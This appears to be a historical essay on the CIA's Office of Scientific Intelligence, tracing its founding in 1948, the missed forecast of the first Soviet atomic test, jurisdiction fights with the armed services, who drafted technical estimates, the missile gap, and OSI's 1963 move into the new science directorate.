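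Scientific intelligence could have been centralised without separating scientists from generalists, because a strong scientific branch inside ORE could have served the whole government. Dulles and his colleagues used the word "branch". They also saw no overriding reason to keep the CIA's nuclear analysts apart in the Office of Special Operations, which ran secret collection. In a footnote they added that the CIA had since taken steps to create a separate scientific office. The National Security Council did not approve their recommendations on science until July 1949, when the office was six months old.

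Arthur Darling, the CIA's first historian, criticized the Dulles report in *The Central Intelligence Agency* (1953) for holding the Director responsible for coordination failures that Darling blamed largely on the other departments. Dulles reportedly disagreed, and as Director he restricted access to the history.

### A hundred posts

On 31 December 1948 the CIA merged ORE's Scientific Branch with the Nuclear Energy Group from the Office of Special Operations to form the Office of Scientific Intelligence (OSI), according to Richelson's *Science, Technology and the CIA* (2001). OSI began work the next day with 100 positions, many of them vacant. Its first head was Willard Machle, who had spent many years in industrial medicine and commanded the army's Armored Medical Research Laboratory during the war.

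Machle had trouble finding staff because the war had interrupted scientific education and many young scientists were tired of government service. Weber admits that the office compromised on the qualifications of many of its hires, so OSI was separate but lacked the high-quality staff that Dulles and his colleagues had assumed it would have.

The shortage pushed OSI towards outside advisers. In early 1951 a panel of eminent scientists around Boston began meeting OSI's leaders to comment on its evidence and papers. They could give only two or three hours at a time to complicated subjects with sketchy evidence, and OSI got little advice it could use. The panel last met in 1959. OSI benefited mainly from the panel's influence, since the first three presidential science advisers had all been members.

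### The bomb that came early

Twice a year the nuclear analysts estimated Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, and the agencies issued the result through a joint committee. According to Weber, the mid-1949 estimate put the first Soviet test no earlier than mid-1951 and more probably in 1953. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), the CIA historian Donald Steury instead cites an OSI paper issued on 24 August 1949, which put the earliest date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August.

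The United States did at least detect the test quickly. William Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes an interim surveillance network that the Defense Department was routinely operating by spring 1949. On 9 September, Hillenkoetter reported abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific to Truman. The first explanation he offered was an atomic explosion in Asia (Burr 2019).

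The forecast depended mainly on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The analysts had hoped to follow the Soviet programme through published papers, but Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on atomic subjects when the war began. Agents supplied little. So the analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate how much uranium ore the Soviet Union had, and assumed that Soviet engineers would take about as long over each step as the Americans had. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, and Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. The analysts concluded that a shortage of ore would slow the programme. They made little allowance for Soviet espionage, or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

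They also had evidence against this conclusion. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers showed that some of it went to a uranium works near Moscow. That much calcium could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

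In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium. But they calculated that the known Soviet ore could not supply reactors of that size, and decided that the Soviets probably had no more than a small pilot reactor. They discounted the calcium figures because of the ore figures, when the calcium was a reason to doubt the ore figures. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

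Part of the error came from a lack of information, since a report on the Urals mines would have undermined the whole argument, and much of the rest came from the analysts' judgement. Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly physicists and engineers, were used to hard data and may have undervalued reports from secret sources. Jones made a similar complaint about weapon designers who judged what an enemy could do by their own work, and many of the analysts had come from the American bomb project.

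Organisation probably mattered less. ORE had forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 as early as October 1946, and the forecast moved towards the later date while the analysts were still in the older offices. OSI was eight months old when the bomb went off and had inherited the analysts and their assumption about ore. The generalists had done no better, as none of the roughly 80 estimates ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The error was also widespread. Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation describes a consensus on 1953 that included American scientists and military leaders, and British intelligence used the same argument about ore to forecast January 1951.

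A closed group of specialists can still make such an error harder to correct. In *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, Gallagher suggests that American atomic intelligence may have become "too tightly controlled conceptually" after the war. Nobody outside the group had the knowledge or standing to insist that the calcium evidence should outweigh the geological evidence. But there is little sign that the CIA let others check the nuclear analysts before 1949, so a separate office probably did not make this worse.

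### Machle and the collectors

On 29 September 1949 Machle wrote to Hillenkoetter about "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence" in estimating the Soviet bomb. He made clear that he meant the reliance on prewar geology, so Steury reads the memorandum as a criticism of analysis. But Machle campaigned for control of collection. According to Weber, the shock of the test led him to attack the Office of Special Operations for failing to provide raw information. The two complaints are consistent, since the analysts had relied on geology partly because they had nothing better.

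Machle had made two trips to Europe that summer to see what agents might obtain. He argued that OSI could produce nothing without information to analyse, and asked for much more say in choosing and guiding secret operations. But the National Security Council (1949) had issued a directive in January, the month OSI opened, that divided the collection of foreign scientific data among the departments. The State Department collected basic science, and the armed services collected what they needed for themselves.

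After months of argument, with a "white paper" from each side, Hillenkoetter upheld the collectors' charter in February 1950. Machle resigned and left on 1 March after fourteen months in the job.

Stuart Hedden, the CIA's Inspector General, found that Machle had been right about the problem. The CIA's *OSI Survey Report* (1952), which contains Hedden's findings, identifies the failure to collect good raw intelligence as the main weakness of scientific intelligence. Collectors without scientific training did not recognise what mattered. Officials rewrote OSI's requests before sending them to the field, which could change the meaning. Abstracters of Soviet journals, who were not scientists either, often missed the important point. Reports took 12 to 15 days to get from the CIA's distribution office to an OSI analyst's desk. Results were best where the analyst dealt directly with the manager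 of the collection.

Hedden wanted the closest contact that security allowed between the analyst and the person who would collect the information, but he did not recommend giving OSI control of the collectors. This remedy was more modest than Machle's, and it would have had much of the benefit without giving analysts a stake in their own sources.

### "Scientific" and "technical"

OSI also argued with other analysts over which subjects it could cover. ORE resented OSI's monopoly on nuclear intelligence, and OSI thought that ORE's studies of weapons production extended too far into research. The two offices settled these disputes field by field. OSI's dispute with the armed services was harder to settle, because they were building up their own technical intelligence staffs and regarded foreign weapons as their business.

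Much of the quarrel was over the meaning of "scientific" and "technical." Some people in OSI counted as "scientific" any foreign development in science or technology that might threaten the United States, which excluded almost nothing. The services took "scientific" to mean basic science and "technical" to mean applied science. Since every weapon is an application of science, this definition gave them responsibility for all weapons. The British had a third rule, under which scientific intelligence followed a development until somebody built a prototype, and technical intelligence took over before mass production. OSI tended to use this rule too, but engineers modify most weapons throughout their lives, so research continues after the prototype.

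OSI first tried to settle the matter through coordination. In the summer of 1949 its staff drafted a directive creating a Scientific Intelligence Committee, and the agencies approved the directive in October. The CIA's *Director of Central Intelligence Directive 3/3 Scientific Intelligence* (1949) lists the committee's members as the CIA, which held the chair, the State Department, the army, the navy, the air force and the Atomic Energy Commission. The committee could decide which fields needed attention and set up working committees in them. These could plan the agencies' work, allocate studies and judge whether collection was adequate. The directive did not define scientific intelligence and left the committee to decide the limits of its own field.

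Weber thinks the services accepted this partly because the committee was also supposed to find out what intelligence Bush's board needed, and the services had failed to provide that intelligence. The committee soon had working groups on atomic energy, biological and chemical warfare, electronics, guided missiles and medicine, and it added aircraft and anti-aircraft weapons in 1950. Most of these were military subjects. In February 1951 the army's member asked whether the committee had any authority over matters that belonged exclusively to the services. He moved to abolish five of the groups, and in April the members split three to three, with the services opposing the civilian agencies.

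The services then set up a rival to the Scientific Intelligence Committee. In January 1952 the committee's air force member announced that the Joint Chiefs of Staff's intelligence committee had formed a technical subcommittee, which soon had groups on missiles, electronics, and biological and chemical warfare. The army's member then complained of unnecessary duplication and asked the Scientific Intelligence Committee to recommend closing its own groups in those fields. The Scientific Intelligence Committee held its last meeting in April.

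The fight delayed OSI's work. The air force photographed possible missile launching ramps in eastern Asia, and one of its intelligence branches objected to OSI seeing the pictures. OSI asked for the negatives to enlarge, but eight weeks later the American command in the Far East still had them.

The CIA survey made much the same case as Jones for a single strong scientific group, and added that fields such as electronics ran through missiles, radar, navigation and fuses. But Hedden thought the services would never give up their own work. He proposed dividing the work as the British did, with the services taking weapons that had reached a known prototype and the CIA taking research and everything up to that stage. His condition was that the services take the job seriously, at a time when the army had just cut its scientific intelligence staff to six.

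### The directive of August 1952

Machle's successor, H. Marshall Chadwell, was conciliatory and had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. General Walter Bedell Smith, the CIA's Director since October 1950, referred the dispute to a committee under Loftus Becker, his deputy for intelligence. On 14 August 1952 the agencies adopted its recommendations as Director of Central Intelligence Directive 3/4 (DCID 3/4).

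The terms, printed in the CIA's *Production of Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (1952), were worse for OSI than Hedden's proposal. The services received primary responsibility for all weapons and military equipment, and for the research leading to new ones, which the prototype rule would have left to the CIA. Their list included guided missiles, radar and germ warfare. OSI kept basic science, medicine other than military medicine, and "scientific resources", meaning the laboratories, training and manpower of foreign science. Its list included astronomy, the history and philosophy of science, and the use of blood substitutes in the Soviet bloc. All the agencies shared responsibility for atomic energy.

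The directive also contained safeguards: no agency had the last word in any field, and the others could record dissents. Any agency could study a subject outside its own field for its own purposes, but it was normally expected to consult the responsible agency before circulating the study elsewhere. The CIA text opens with the concession that a complete separation of interests was neither possible nor necessarily desirable. A new Scientific Estimates Committee, with an elected chairman, replaced the old committee and worked mainly on contributions to national estimates.

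Weber calls the directive "a stunning reversal" and writes that OSI spent more energy over the next five years trying to undo it than on any other issue. The office had lost most of the subjects that policy-makers asked about, and its staff feared that it would not survive. Weber wrote from OSI's point of view, however, and the services had a reasonable claim to study the weapons they might have to face.

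The exception was atomic energy, the only field in which Weber thinks OSI achieved much in the early 1950s. There it had experienced staff, a recognised subject and an established joint committee, and its analysts drafted the national estimate. ORE failed to gain a role in this work, and OSI kept the leading role even after the 1952 directive gave every agency an equal claim. OSI also made its worst mistake in this field, so its secure position did not make it accurate.

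A branch inside a general office can share its parent's customers, files and mandate. After the CIA moved its scientists out of the general analysis office, they had to negotiate for all three with people who had reasons to refuse. The 1949 directive gave OSI a claim over almost everything, but the military services had agreed to almost none of it, so the directive alarmed them without binding them. The 1952 directive set a clear boundary, but it left out questions that OSI's readers wanted answered. A separate unit needs an area of responsibility that others recognise and that includes such questions.

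OSI worked around the restrictions where it could. It kept analysing weapons under the name "applied science", arguing that the Director needed such work in order to coordinate everyone else's. In February 1959 the agencies set up another Scientific Intelligence Committee, with a charter much like the first one's, and Weber records that this ended the 1952 restrictions. By then the U-2 spy plane had brought back photographs that needed scientists to interpret them, and the Soviet satellite Sputnik had created a demand for OSI's work. Weber concluded that nobody could dispute the office's right to a job it did well enough. In 1952, though, the services had been able to withhold the evidence OSI needed to show that it could do the job well.

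## Who drafts a technical estimate, 1950 to 1965

The directive of August 1952 divided subjects among the agencies but did not settle who would write the text the President read. Generalists at the Office of National Estimates (ONE) wrote it on most subjects, using contributions from specialists. The specialists wrote the estimates of the Soviet nuclear programme themselves and sent them straight to the heads of the agencies. Sherman Kent, the historian who ran ONE, began to object to this in 1953, but ONE did not take over the drafting until 1965.

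### A board to judge other people's research

ONE replaced a procedure in which drafters and critics seldom met. In his official history for the CIA (1971), Montague recalled that the old general office, ORE, sent its drafts to the other agencies by courier and got back scornful written comments after long delays. ORE accepted whichever comments it liked, then sent the revised text separately to each agency head, any of whom might raise a new objection. The Director never saw an estimate until it was printed.

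When General Walter Bedell Smith became Director in October 1950, several people had reforms to suggest. William Donovan, who had led the wartime Office of Strategic Services, proposed a small "Evaluation Group" that would include a mature scholar, a strategist who knew what each of the armed services could do, a scientist who kept up with new inventions, and two or three men of wide experience. Researchers would gather and arrange the information, but the group would draw the conclusions, because letting the researchers do both would be, he wrote, "like a cashier being his own auditor".

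Smith put the idea into practice as the Board of National Estimates, a panel of senior people at the head of ONE. He first tried to recruit an admiral and a general, not a scientist. The historian William Langer was ONE's first head. Kent recalled in *The First Year of the Office of National Estimates* that Langer had also given him his start in intelligence, in 1941.

Montague pointed out that Smith could have coordinated the agencies' opinions without a board. He thought Smith wanted advice from a group with no loyalty to a department or to the office that had supplied the evidence. The loyalties he had in mind included a preference for the findings of the CIA's own Office of Scientific Intelligence (OSI). In 1951 Smith adopted the Board's position on an estimate, although most of the agency heads disagreed with it.

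The Board was partly a check on specialists, but it had limited means of checking them. A historian could notice that a contribution contradicted itself or presented a guess as fact, but would struggle to tell whether a reactor needed more uranium than the known mines could supply. ONE also relied on the departments for much of its research, and Montague wrote that their contributions remained of doubtful reliability. If Air Force analysts made a mistake about a missile, the Board's best hope of catching it was a second group of missile analysts elsewhere in the government.

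### Kent and Becker in 1952

In 1952 a lawyer and a historian handled the question of who drafts technical estimates on behalf of the CIA's analysts. That January the CIA (1952) announced that Loftus Becker, a partner in a New York law firm, had become a deputy to the Director, and that Kent, a Yale professor, had become an assistant director. Becker supervised the agency's analytic offices, including ONE and OSI, and chaired the committee that divided scientific and technical intelligence between the CIA and the armed services.

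Smith would have preferred an outside judge, and in 1951 he asked Karl Compton to survey the whole field. Compton, who had chaired the research board that Vannevar Bush once headed, agreed in September but later withdrew. The members of Becker's committee represented the agencies in dispute, and Montague considered its work a negotiation, unlike the independent survey Compton might have made. By then the services' members were in effect refusing to work in the joint scientific committee, so Smith had little choice.

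On 1 July 1952, six weeks before the agencies adopted the committee's recommendations, Kent sent Becker a paper, the CIA's *The Problem of Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (1952). The covering note came from the Assistant Director for National Estimates, which was Kent's post, and a CIA booklet on OSI lists a Kent memorandum on the subject. The paper is easy to credit to Becker by mistake because of how archives have filed it. The CIA's online document collection, *The Original Wizards of Langley*, lists it with a separate memorandum from Becker to the State Department's special assistant for intelligence. The Black Vault's copy of that collection, *Original Wizards of Langley* (2015), stores Kent's paper under a file name that includes Becker's name.

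Kent meant the paper for Becker personally. It probably did little to change the outcome, because Becker had made up his mind by January. He told Smith then that the services should improve their own scientific and technical coverage, and that the CIA's joint committee should keep to subjects it could handle better than they could.

Becker, the Deputy Director for Intelligence (DD/I), explained himself to OSI's head, Marshall Chadwell, on 18 August, four days after the new directive. The CIA's *DD/I's Interpretation of the 'Becker' S & T Committee Report* (1952) records their talk. Becker began by denying that he had repudiated OSI. He said he had read all the earlier surveys of scientific intelligence and had concluded that the office should carry on with its existing programme.

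Becker did want OSI to deal with the Defense Department differently. Some people felt that OSI had oversold its responsibility for coordinating everyone else's work. He wanted it to stress instead that it needed to know about weapons because it had to report on current developments.

Becker then described the field as a spectrum, with the CIA handling basic science for everyone at one end and the Defense Department handling technical intelligence for everyone at the other. Each side had an interest in the whole range, strongest at its own end. Inside the CIA, OSI's duties included supporting the national estimates. OSI could take the initiative in forming groups with the services on some of the shared subjects, as long as the groups were not called committees, but not on guided missiles, which belonged more clearly to the Defense Department. The CIA would review the arrangement in about six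 months, after talking to outsiders.

Becker's spectrum improved on the earlier arguments, in which each side had looked for the exact point where "scientific" became "technical". Becker accepted that there was no such point. But his scheme did not help when OSI and the Air Force disagreed about a missile's range, and nearly all the subjects policy-makers cared about most were at the Defense Department's end.

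His advice about OSI's "need to know" was tactically sensible, because other offices feel less threatened by a claim to information than by a claim to supervise them. But it did not oblige anyone to hand the information over, and the services had already kept OSI waiting for photographs it needed.

Becker's point about the national estimates was more useful to OSI, because no armed service could claim to be the CIA's own adviser. Generalists judging a service's figures needed a second opinion from someone who understood the weapon. OSI's staff gave such opinions throughout the 1950s, and Weber records that they came to call this work "keeping the Services honest".

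### A committee that could only contribute

The directive had left the new Scientific Estimates Committee little to do except prepare contributions to national estimates. Weber describes how its members tested that limit. They elected John Routh of OSI as chairman at their first meeting, in September 1952, and by the second the military and civilian members were again arguing about the committee's purpose.

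The committee did its routine work well enough. When ONE needed a medical section for its estimate of the Soviet bloc's capabilities, the committee called a special conference to write it, and soon did the same for other subjects. It also published a yearly catalogue of the agencies' technical studies and a list of priorities for collectors.

The committee was not allowed to issue its own studies, so its members tried to have them adopted as national estimates. In 1954 they circulated a paper on biological warfare, hoping it would become the basis for an estimate. The agency heads replied that the paper already met the need, and no national estimate followed. In 1956 the committee tried again with a study of Soviet science and technology. This time its members worked out the terms of reference with ONE before anyone began writing, and the study became a national estimate that year. The specialists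 had more influence when they helped decide the questions, because the drafters of an estimate can easily decline a finished paper they did not ask for.

Disagreement among its members hampered the committee, as did its narrow charter. In its fifth annual report, the committee listed detailed studies of its own as an aim for the coming year. The agency heads did not object, but the members could not agree on how to produce the studies. This impasse helped bring about the committee's replacement in 1959.

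### The estimate that bypassed the Board

The nuclear specialists had an older and much stronger committee, which dated from 1947 and was called the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC) from 1949. Its members came from several agencies, but OSI did most of the supporting work. Until the mid-1950s JAEIC alone drafted the estimate of the Soviet nuclear programme, settled the text among its members and submitted it directly to the Intelligence Advisory Committee, on which the agency heads sat. Weber says every other national estimate went through ONE and its Board.

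JAEIC's authority survived a severe review after the surprise of the first Soviet test in 1949, and the reorganisation of 1952, which abolished the other joint committees on weapons. Weber suggests that one reason was that a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, controlled American atomic energy, so the armed services were mostly users of nuclear intelligence and had less authority in the field to defend.

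Weber also explains that the agency heads saw nothing unreasonable in letting specialists draft because the Soviet programme was still mainly in research and development. He does not say why this mattered, but the reason is easy to infer. At that stage, readers of an estimate want to know how much plutonium the reactors have made, what kinds of weapon the engineers have tested and what they will probably test next. A physicist can answer such questions without knowing much about Soviet strategy, and a generalist who rewrites the answers may introduce mistakes.

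Once the weapons are in service, readers start asking how many bombers and missiles can carry the warheads, how the rival will divide a limited stock of nuclear material among them, and what targets it plans to hit. Warhead specialists can answer these questions only in part. If one group of specialists has written about the warheads and another about the bombers, somebody has to make the two papers consistent.

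In 1953 Kent first questioned whether JAEIC's role was proper. The exception increasingly irritated ONE, and over the following years he occasionally tried to have the responsibility moved. His position followed from the reasons for having the Board. OSI's analysts did much of the research on Soviet nuclear weapons, drafted the estimate and supplied the committee that approved it, so they were reviewing their own work. The members from other agencies provided some check, but nuclear specialists tend to share the same training and assumptions. The 1949 forecast had shown that such a group needed a critic, though the generalists of the time had done no better.

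Specialists also had trouble writing for people outside their field. Before 1954 OSI published its findings with little consistency in format or style. Its managers then set up an internal board to review the substance and presentation of its papers. According to Weber, it became steadily clearer that the office had to put its judgements in terms a layman could understand, which was the regular work of ONE's drafters.

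Kent was defending his office's authority as well as a principle, and generalists challenged that authority too. In July 1952 Becker ruled that the Board should review every intelligence memorandum that the CIA wrote for the White House. The Office of Current Intelligence, which reported on daily events, ignored him. Its head, Huntington Sheldon, let his staff brief one of that year's presidential candidates without consulting ONE, and then refused to attend the Board's meeting to review the next briefing. Kent later told Montague that dealing with Sheldon was like pressing on a pillow. The dispute faded without a settlement. JAEIC's independence was therefore part of a wider problem, since any office with its own knowledge and readers had little reason to submit drafts to the Board.

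In December 1955 the agency heads changed JAEIC's charter. Weber writes that they "regularized" the handling of the nuclear estimate, which presumably means that the draft now went through ONE like the other estimates. The agency heads also took the study of bombers and missiles away from the committee and left it the warheads and any nuclear engines. But the specialists kept drafting the nuclear estimate until ONE took over in 1965.

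If that reading is right, specialists wrote the nuclear estimate for about a decade and generalists reviewed it. This was a sensible compromise, because generalists could not rewrite the physics but someone outside the group could still question it. Weber does not report whether the estimates became more or less accurate after either change, so the side that won the argument may not have been right.

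### The missile committee

Missiles were the obvious next subject for a committee like JAEIC, which is why the Defense Department resisted creating one. Until 1955 the agencies coordinated their missile work through a temporary subcommittee of the Scientific Estimates Committee. In June 1955 the agency heads asked the Scientific Estimates Committee to consider a separate body. Its members answered that they could do the job themselves if their committee were stronger, but OSI and others disagreed.

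A review group set up in July recommended a joint effort that included the CIA, but the Defense Department's members refused to accept the recommendation. Weber thinks they feared that agreeing to such a committee would mean admitting that the CIA had a role in missile intelligence. Only the Air Force's representative sided with the CIA.

Allen Dulles, by then the Director, wrote to the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, before asking the National Security Council for a ruling. Wilson supported him on 9 January 1956, and the Guided Missiles Intelligence Committee was created on 31 January. Among other concessions, Dulles accepted a chairman from the Defense Department. The CIA first held the chair in 1962, when it went to Albert Wheelon, the physicist who had just become head of OSI. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, Wheelon and his colleagues spent long hours searching aerial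 photographs of the island for Soviet missiles, while JAEIC's members made a parallel effort.

Unlike the Scientific Estimates Committee, the missile committee could produce its own studies, but it never gained JAEIC's privilege of sending forward a national estimate without going through ONE. After January 1956, one group of specialists dealt with Soviet warheads and another with the missiles that would carry them, and ONE had to combine their findings with judgements about Soviet plans. This division strengthened the case for generalist drafters, because neither committee could have written the whole estimate, but it also made the drafters more dependent on what the committees told them.

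### Task forces and outside scientists

OSI also tried to improve its work on its hardest subjects by reassigning its own analysts. In 1954 its managers could not say whether the Soviet Union had an active offensive biological weapons programme or how far its missile development had progressed. They formed two teams of analysts from several of OSI's scientific divisions, Task Force Able for biological weapons and Task Force Baker for missiles. After several months of intensive work, neither team had reached any startling new conclusion, though both had usefully assembled what the office already knew.

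Weber concludes from the experiment that putting analysts together did not make up for missing information, and that the arrangement caused strains among the managers that almost guaranteed failure. Each analyst answered to both his task force leader and the chief of his permanent division. If he pleased the first and annoyed the second, he could not tell how his performance rating would be affected. OSI's managers were also unwilling to give the team leaders full authority during the exercise. The office never again tried anything on that scale.

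These quarrels arose even though both teams drew their members from one scientific office and nobody had to work with historians or economists. An engineer on loan to a team of political analysts would face the same doubt about who decided his promotion, and his temporary superior would also be unable to judge his technical work. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether mixed teams produce better analysis, because collectors had gathered so little information on either subject that even a well-run team might have found nothing new.

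A panel of Boston scientists began advising OSI in 1951 without joining the office. One of OSI's consultants had proposed the panel late in 1950 on behalf of men who worked on American weapons and worried about how little the government knew of Soviet ones. James Killian was its first chairman. Montague compares it to the "Princeton Consultants", who advised ONE. The panel was a useful sounding board for its first few years.

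According to Weber, the briefings were a considerable burden on OSI's staff, who got little back from such short meetings. The panel members were also in demand elsewhere, and it became hard to gather enough of them to make a meeting worthwhile. Both sides let the meetings become less frequent until they stopped. Killian was still active on the panel when he became President Eisenhower's science adviser in November 1957. Montague thought the support of such men was invaluable during OSI's troubles with the armed services.

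Eminent scientists were more useful when OSI stopped asking them to review its papers and they looked instead for new ways to collect and analyse information. Killian and other leading scientists did this in the mid-1950s on a separate group, the Technological Capabilities Panel. They strongly supported the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Weber says that no other source of information changed OSI's work so quickly or so widely. A leading scientist can suggest a new kind of camera after a few meetings, but weighing five years of fragmentary evidence about a Soviet factory takes much longer.

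By the late 1950s OSI was also working closely with the laboratories and companies that built similar American systems, including the Livermore and Sandia nuclear laboratories and the aerospace firm TRW. According to a CIA booklet drawn largely from an essay by a former OSI manager, the contractors had unusually broad access to intelligence and wide freedom to define their studies, and they taught OSI's analysts as they worked. This arrangement avoided the panel's main weakness, lack of time, but brought back the danger that R. V. Jones had seen in relying on one's own weapon designers.

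### What the missile gap shows

The missile gap is a good test of how much these arrangements mattered. When the agencies greatly overestimated the Soviet Union's future missile force in December 1957, they had nearly everything the reformers of 1950 to 1956 had asked for. Generalists drafted the estimate, OSI's scientists could check the services' figures, and the missile committee had been meeting for almost two years.

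The scientists had done well on the technical question of whether the Soviet Union could launch a satellite. In June 1957 OSI's representatives told Congress that it could do so at any time, and Sputnik went up on 4 October. American defence experts then used the launch to estimate the strength of the Soviet missile force, which Weber considers a rather meagre basis for such an estimate. The launch showed that Soviet engineers had a powerful rocket, but not how many the government had ordered.

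Technical analysts seldom estimated how many weapons the Soviets had. The CIA booklet describes their work as mainly the study of the weapons' quality. They built computer models of Soviet missiles and refined them until the results matched the tests that American sensors had observed. Counting missiles required pictures of Soviet missile bases. The U-2 supplied some until the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, and satellites began to photograph the country that August. These pictures ended the belief in a missile gap in 1961, without any change in how the agencies drafted estimates.

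Specialists drafted the nuclear estimate, but whether they would have produced a better missile figure than ONE depends on which specialists had drafted the estimate. Air Force intelligence, the source of the highest figures, had its own missile experts. The missile committee, which had a chairman from the Defense Department, might have produced a figure at least as high as ONE's. Organisation did affect how much of the disagreement readers could see, because an estimate issued with dissents showed them that the Army and Navy expected far fewer missiles.

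Readers also heard about Soviet missiles from people who did not draft estimates. After Sputnik, Herbert Scoville, who ran OSI from 1955 to 1962, became the CIA's usual spokesman on technical subjects to White House staff and Congress. He was among the CIA officials who briefed Lyndon Johnson's Senate committee in 1958 and 1959, when its members feared that the United States was behind in missiles and in training engineers. Speaking to senators in person, with no board editing what they said, gave scientists a better hearing than ever before and weakened the rule that the Board should judge what the nation's leaders were told.

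The CIA sometimes went back to test an old estimate. The intelligence agencies issued one on Soviet guided missiles in 1954 and a supplement in 1955. The CIA later made a validity study of the 1954 estimate, included in its *Original Wizards of Langley* collection. Comparing an estimate with what happened in this way cannot show whether a different drafter would have done better with the same evidence, because nobody had written a rival draft.

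Agencies continued to disagree as the evidence improved. According to the CIA booklet, they agreed in their 1959 estimate on what Soviet missiles and space vehicles could do, though the services disagreed widely at the time on how many missiles there would be. By October 1964 they disagreed about both the capabilities of Soviet intercontinental missiles and the number of sites. In 1965 analysts with identical data disagreed about whether and how the Soviet Union was improving its anti-aircraft missiles. The booklet attributes this mainly to the larger quantity of data, which gave analysts more to interpret in different ways.

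The choice of drafter probably made little difference to the missile gap estimates, because nobody had the evidence to correct them. It mattered more in the mid-1960s, when each side in a dispute had its own specialists and plenty of data, and the drafter had to decide which reading went into the main text and which into a footnote.

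## The CIA, 1962 to 1980: analysts placed with the engineers, then returned to the other analysts

While the agencies argued over who should draft technical estimates, the CIA changed where its technical analysts worked. Until 1963 the Office of Scientific Intelligence (OSI) had its own head and staff but belonged to the Directorate of Intelligence, the part of the CIA that analysed information, alongside the offices for economics, current events and national estimates. In August 1963 it moved to a new directorate whose main business was building and running spy planes and satellites. The move took OSI further from the generalists and much closer to the people who collected its information. R. V. Jones had wanted something similar in 1945, when he asked to put British scientific intelligence inside MI6.

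### A directorate for science

James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, had pressed for such a directorate for years. *Science and Technology*, a CIA article by Welzenbach, traces the idea to the 1955 report of the Technological Capabilities Panel, which held that agents obtained little of significance inside the Soviet Union. Richard Bissell ran the U-2 project that the panel had backed, and when he became head of the CIA's secret operations in 1959 he took the project's staff with him. Land and Killian disliked mixing science with covert action, and Land was angry to learn that Bissell had used the U-2 in the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

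Both men sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, and they urged the new Director, John McCone, to bring the CIA's technical work together. In February 1962 McCone created a Directorate for Research under Herbert Scoville, until then the head of OSI. OSI was supposed to move with him, but Ray Cline, who took charge of the analysis directorate in April, refused to give it up because he thought losing it would weaken "CIA's analytical voice". Richard Helms, Bissell's successor, also kept the division that equipped his officers. Scoville resigned in April 1963 and complained, in a letter Richelson quotes, of "a continuous series of frustrations".

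Cline had a reasonable case. A full answer about a Soviet missile needed engineers as well as economists and political analysts, and he could not promise one if the engineers worked for someone else.

Albert Wheelon, a 33-year-old physicist, replaced Scoville at OSI in June 1962. He had spent nine years working on American long-range missiles, mainly their guidance, at the company later called TRW. He had taken the job on the understanding that OSI would move. In CIA's *Charting a Technical Revolution*, a 1998 interview, he recalled that he instead found himself working for Cline. He said Cline thought that analysts were interchangeable and that an economist could handle a scientific problem as well as a scientist could. Wheelon allowed that Cline might have been right, but did not believe it. Cline might have described his own view differently.

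Wheelon thought that OSI was wasting its talent. Sayre Stevens, an able analyst, told him he was working on Soviet windmills. Wheelon moved people to more important problems, and someone from the Inspector General's office soon came to ask him about unhappy staff.

Wheelon's years at TRW had also taught him to worry about who controlled an analyst's work. In 1957 the CIA invited him and 25 other American missile and nuclear experts to Washington to study U-2 photographs, because its own photo interpreters, many of them trained in forestry, were getting little technical information from the pictures. He and his colleagues in California then went on analysing Soviet missiles for the Air Force, which was also their main customer for American missiles. The Air Force expected them to support its positions in arguments with other agencies, and refused to circulate findings that did not. In one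 dispute the Air Force held that a Soviet weapon, whose name the CIA blacked out of the released interview, was large. Wheelon's group disagreed, and the Air Force suppressed the group's results.

TRW gave up the work. In the summer of 1960 Scoville and Robert Amory, Cline's predecessor, took it over on new terms. The CIA would try to supply the raw data and would circulate the results whether or not it agreed with them. The TRW analysts were weapon builders, the kind of expert Jones distrusted, but the trouble came from the original customer, which had its own missiles to justify and could decide who read the analysis.

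Wheelon soon met a milder form of the same pressure inside the CIA. In the summer of 1962 he spent his evenings reading agents' reports and became convinced that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. He argued for several hours with Sherman Kent, whose office was drafting an estimate that the Soviets would not do so. Kent listened politely but did not change the draft. After the missiles were discovered, an official scolded Wheelon for disagreeing with Cline and the estimators. McCone, who had also expected missiles, was impressed by Wheelon.

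McCone offered Wheelon Scoville's post in 1963. Wheelon at first declined, because he thought a science directorate that did not control all the agency's scientific work was bound to fail. McCone persuaded him by promising him OSI, the computer staff and a higher pay scale for scientists and engineers. The Directorate of Science and Technology was created on 5 August. Weber writes that OSI's staff learned only then that their transfer had been part of the deal.

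### Analysts and sensors

Wheelon thought intelligence analysis worked much like experimental physics. A physicist gets a partial result, thinks of an explanation, works out what else would be true if it were right, and designs another experiment to check. An analyst can do the same only if he has some say in what the collectors record next.

Missile tests were the best example. Soviet engineers fitted missiles with sensors that radioed readings, called telemetry, to the ground, so that they could find the fault if a flight failed. American stations recorded the telemetry as hundreds of separate traces, and analysts had to work out which sensor each trace came from. According to the CIA booklet on OSI, they could then calculate the missile's range, its fuel use and the weight it could carry, and judge whether it could deliver several warheads to different targets. Someone who does this work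 knows which missing signal would answer an open question.

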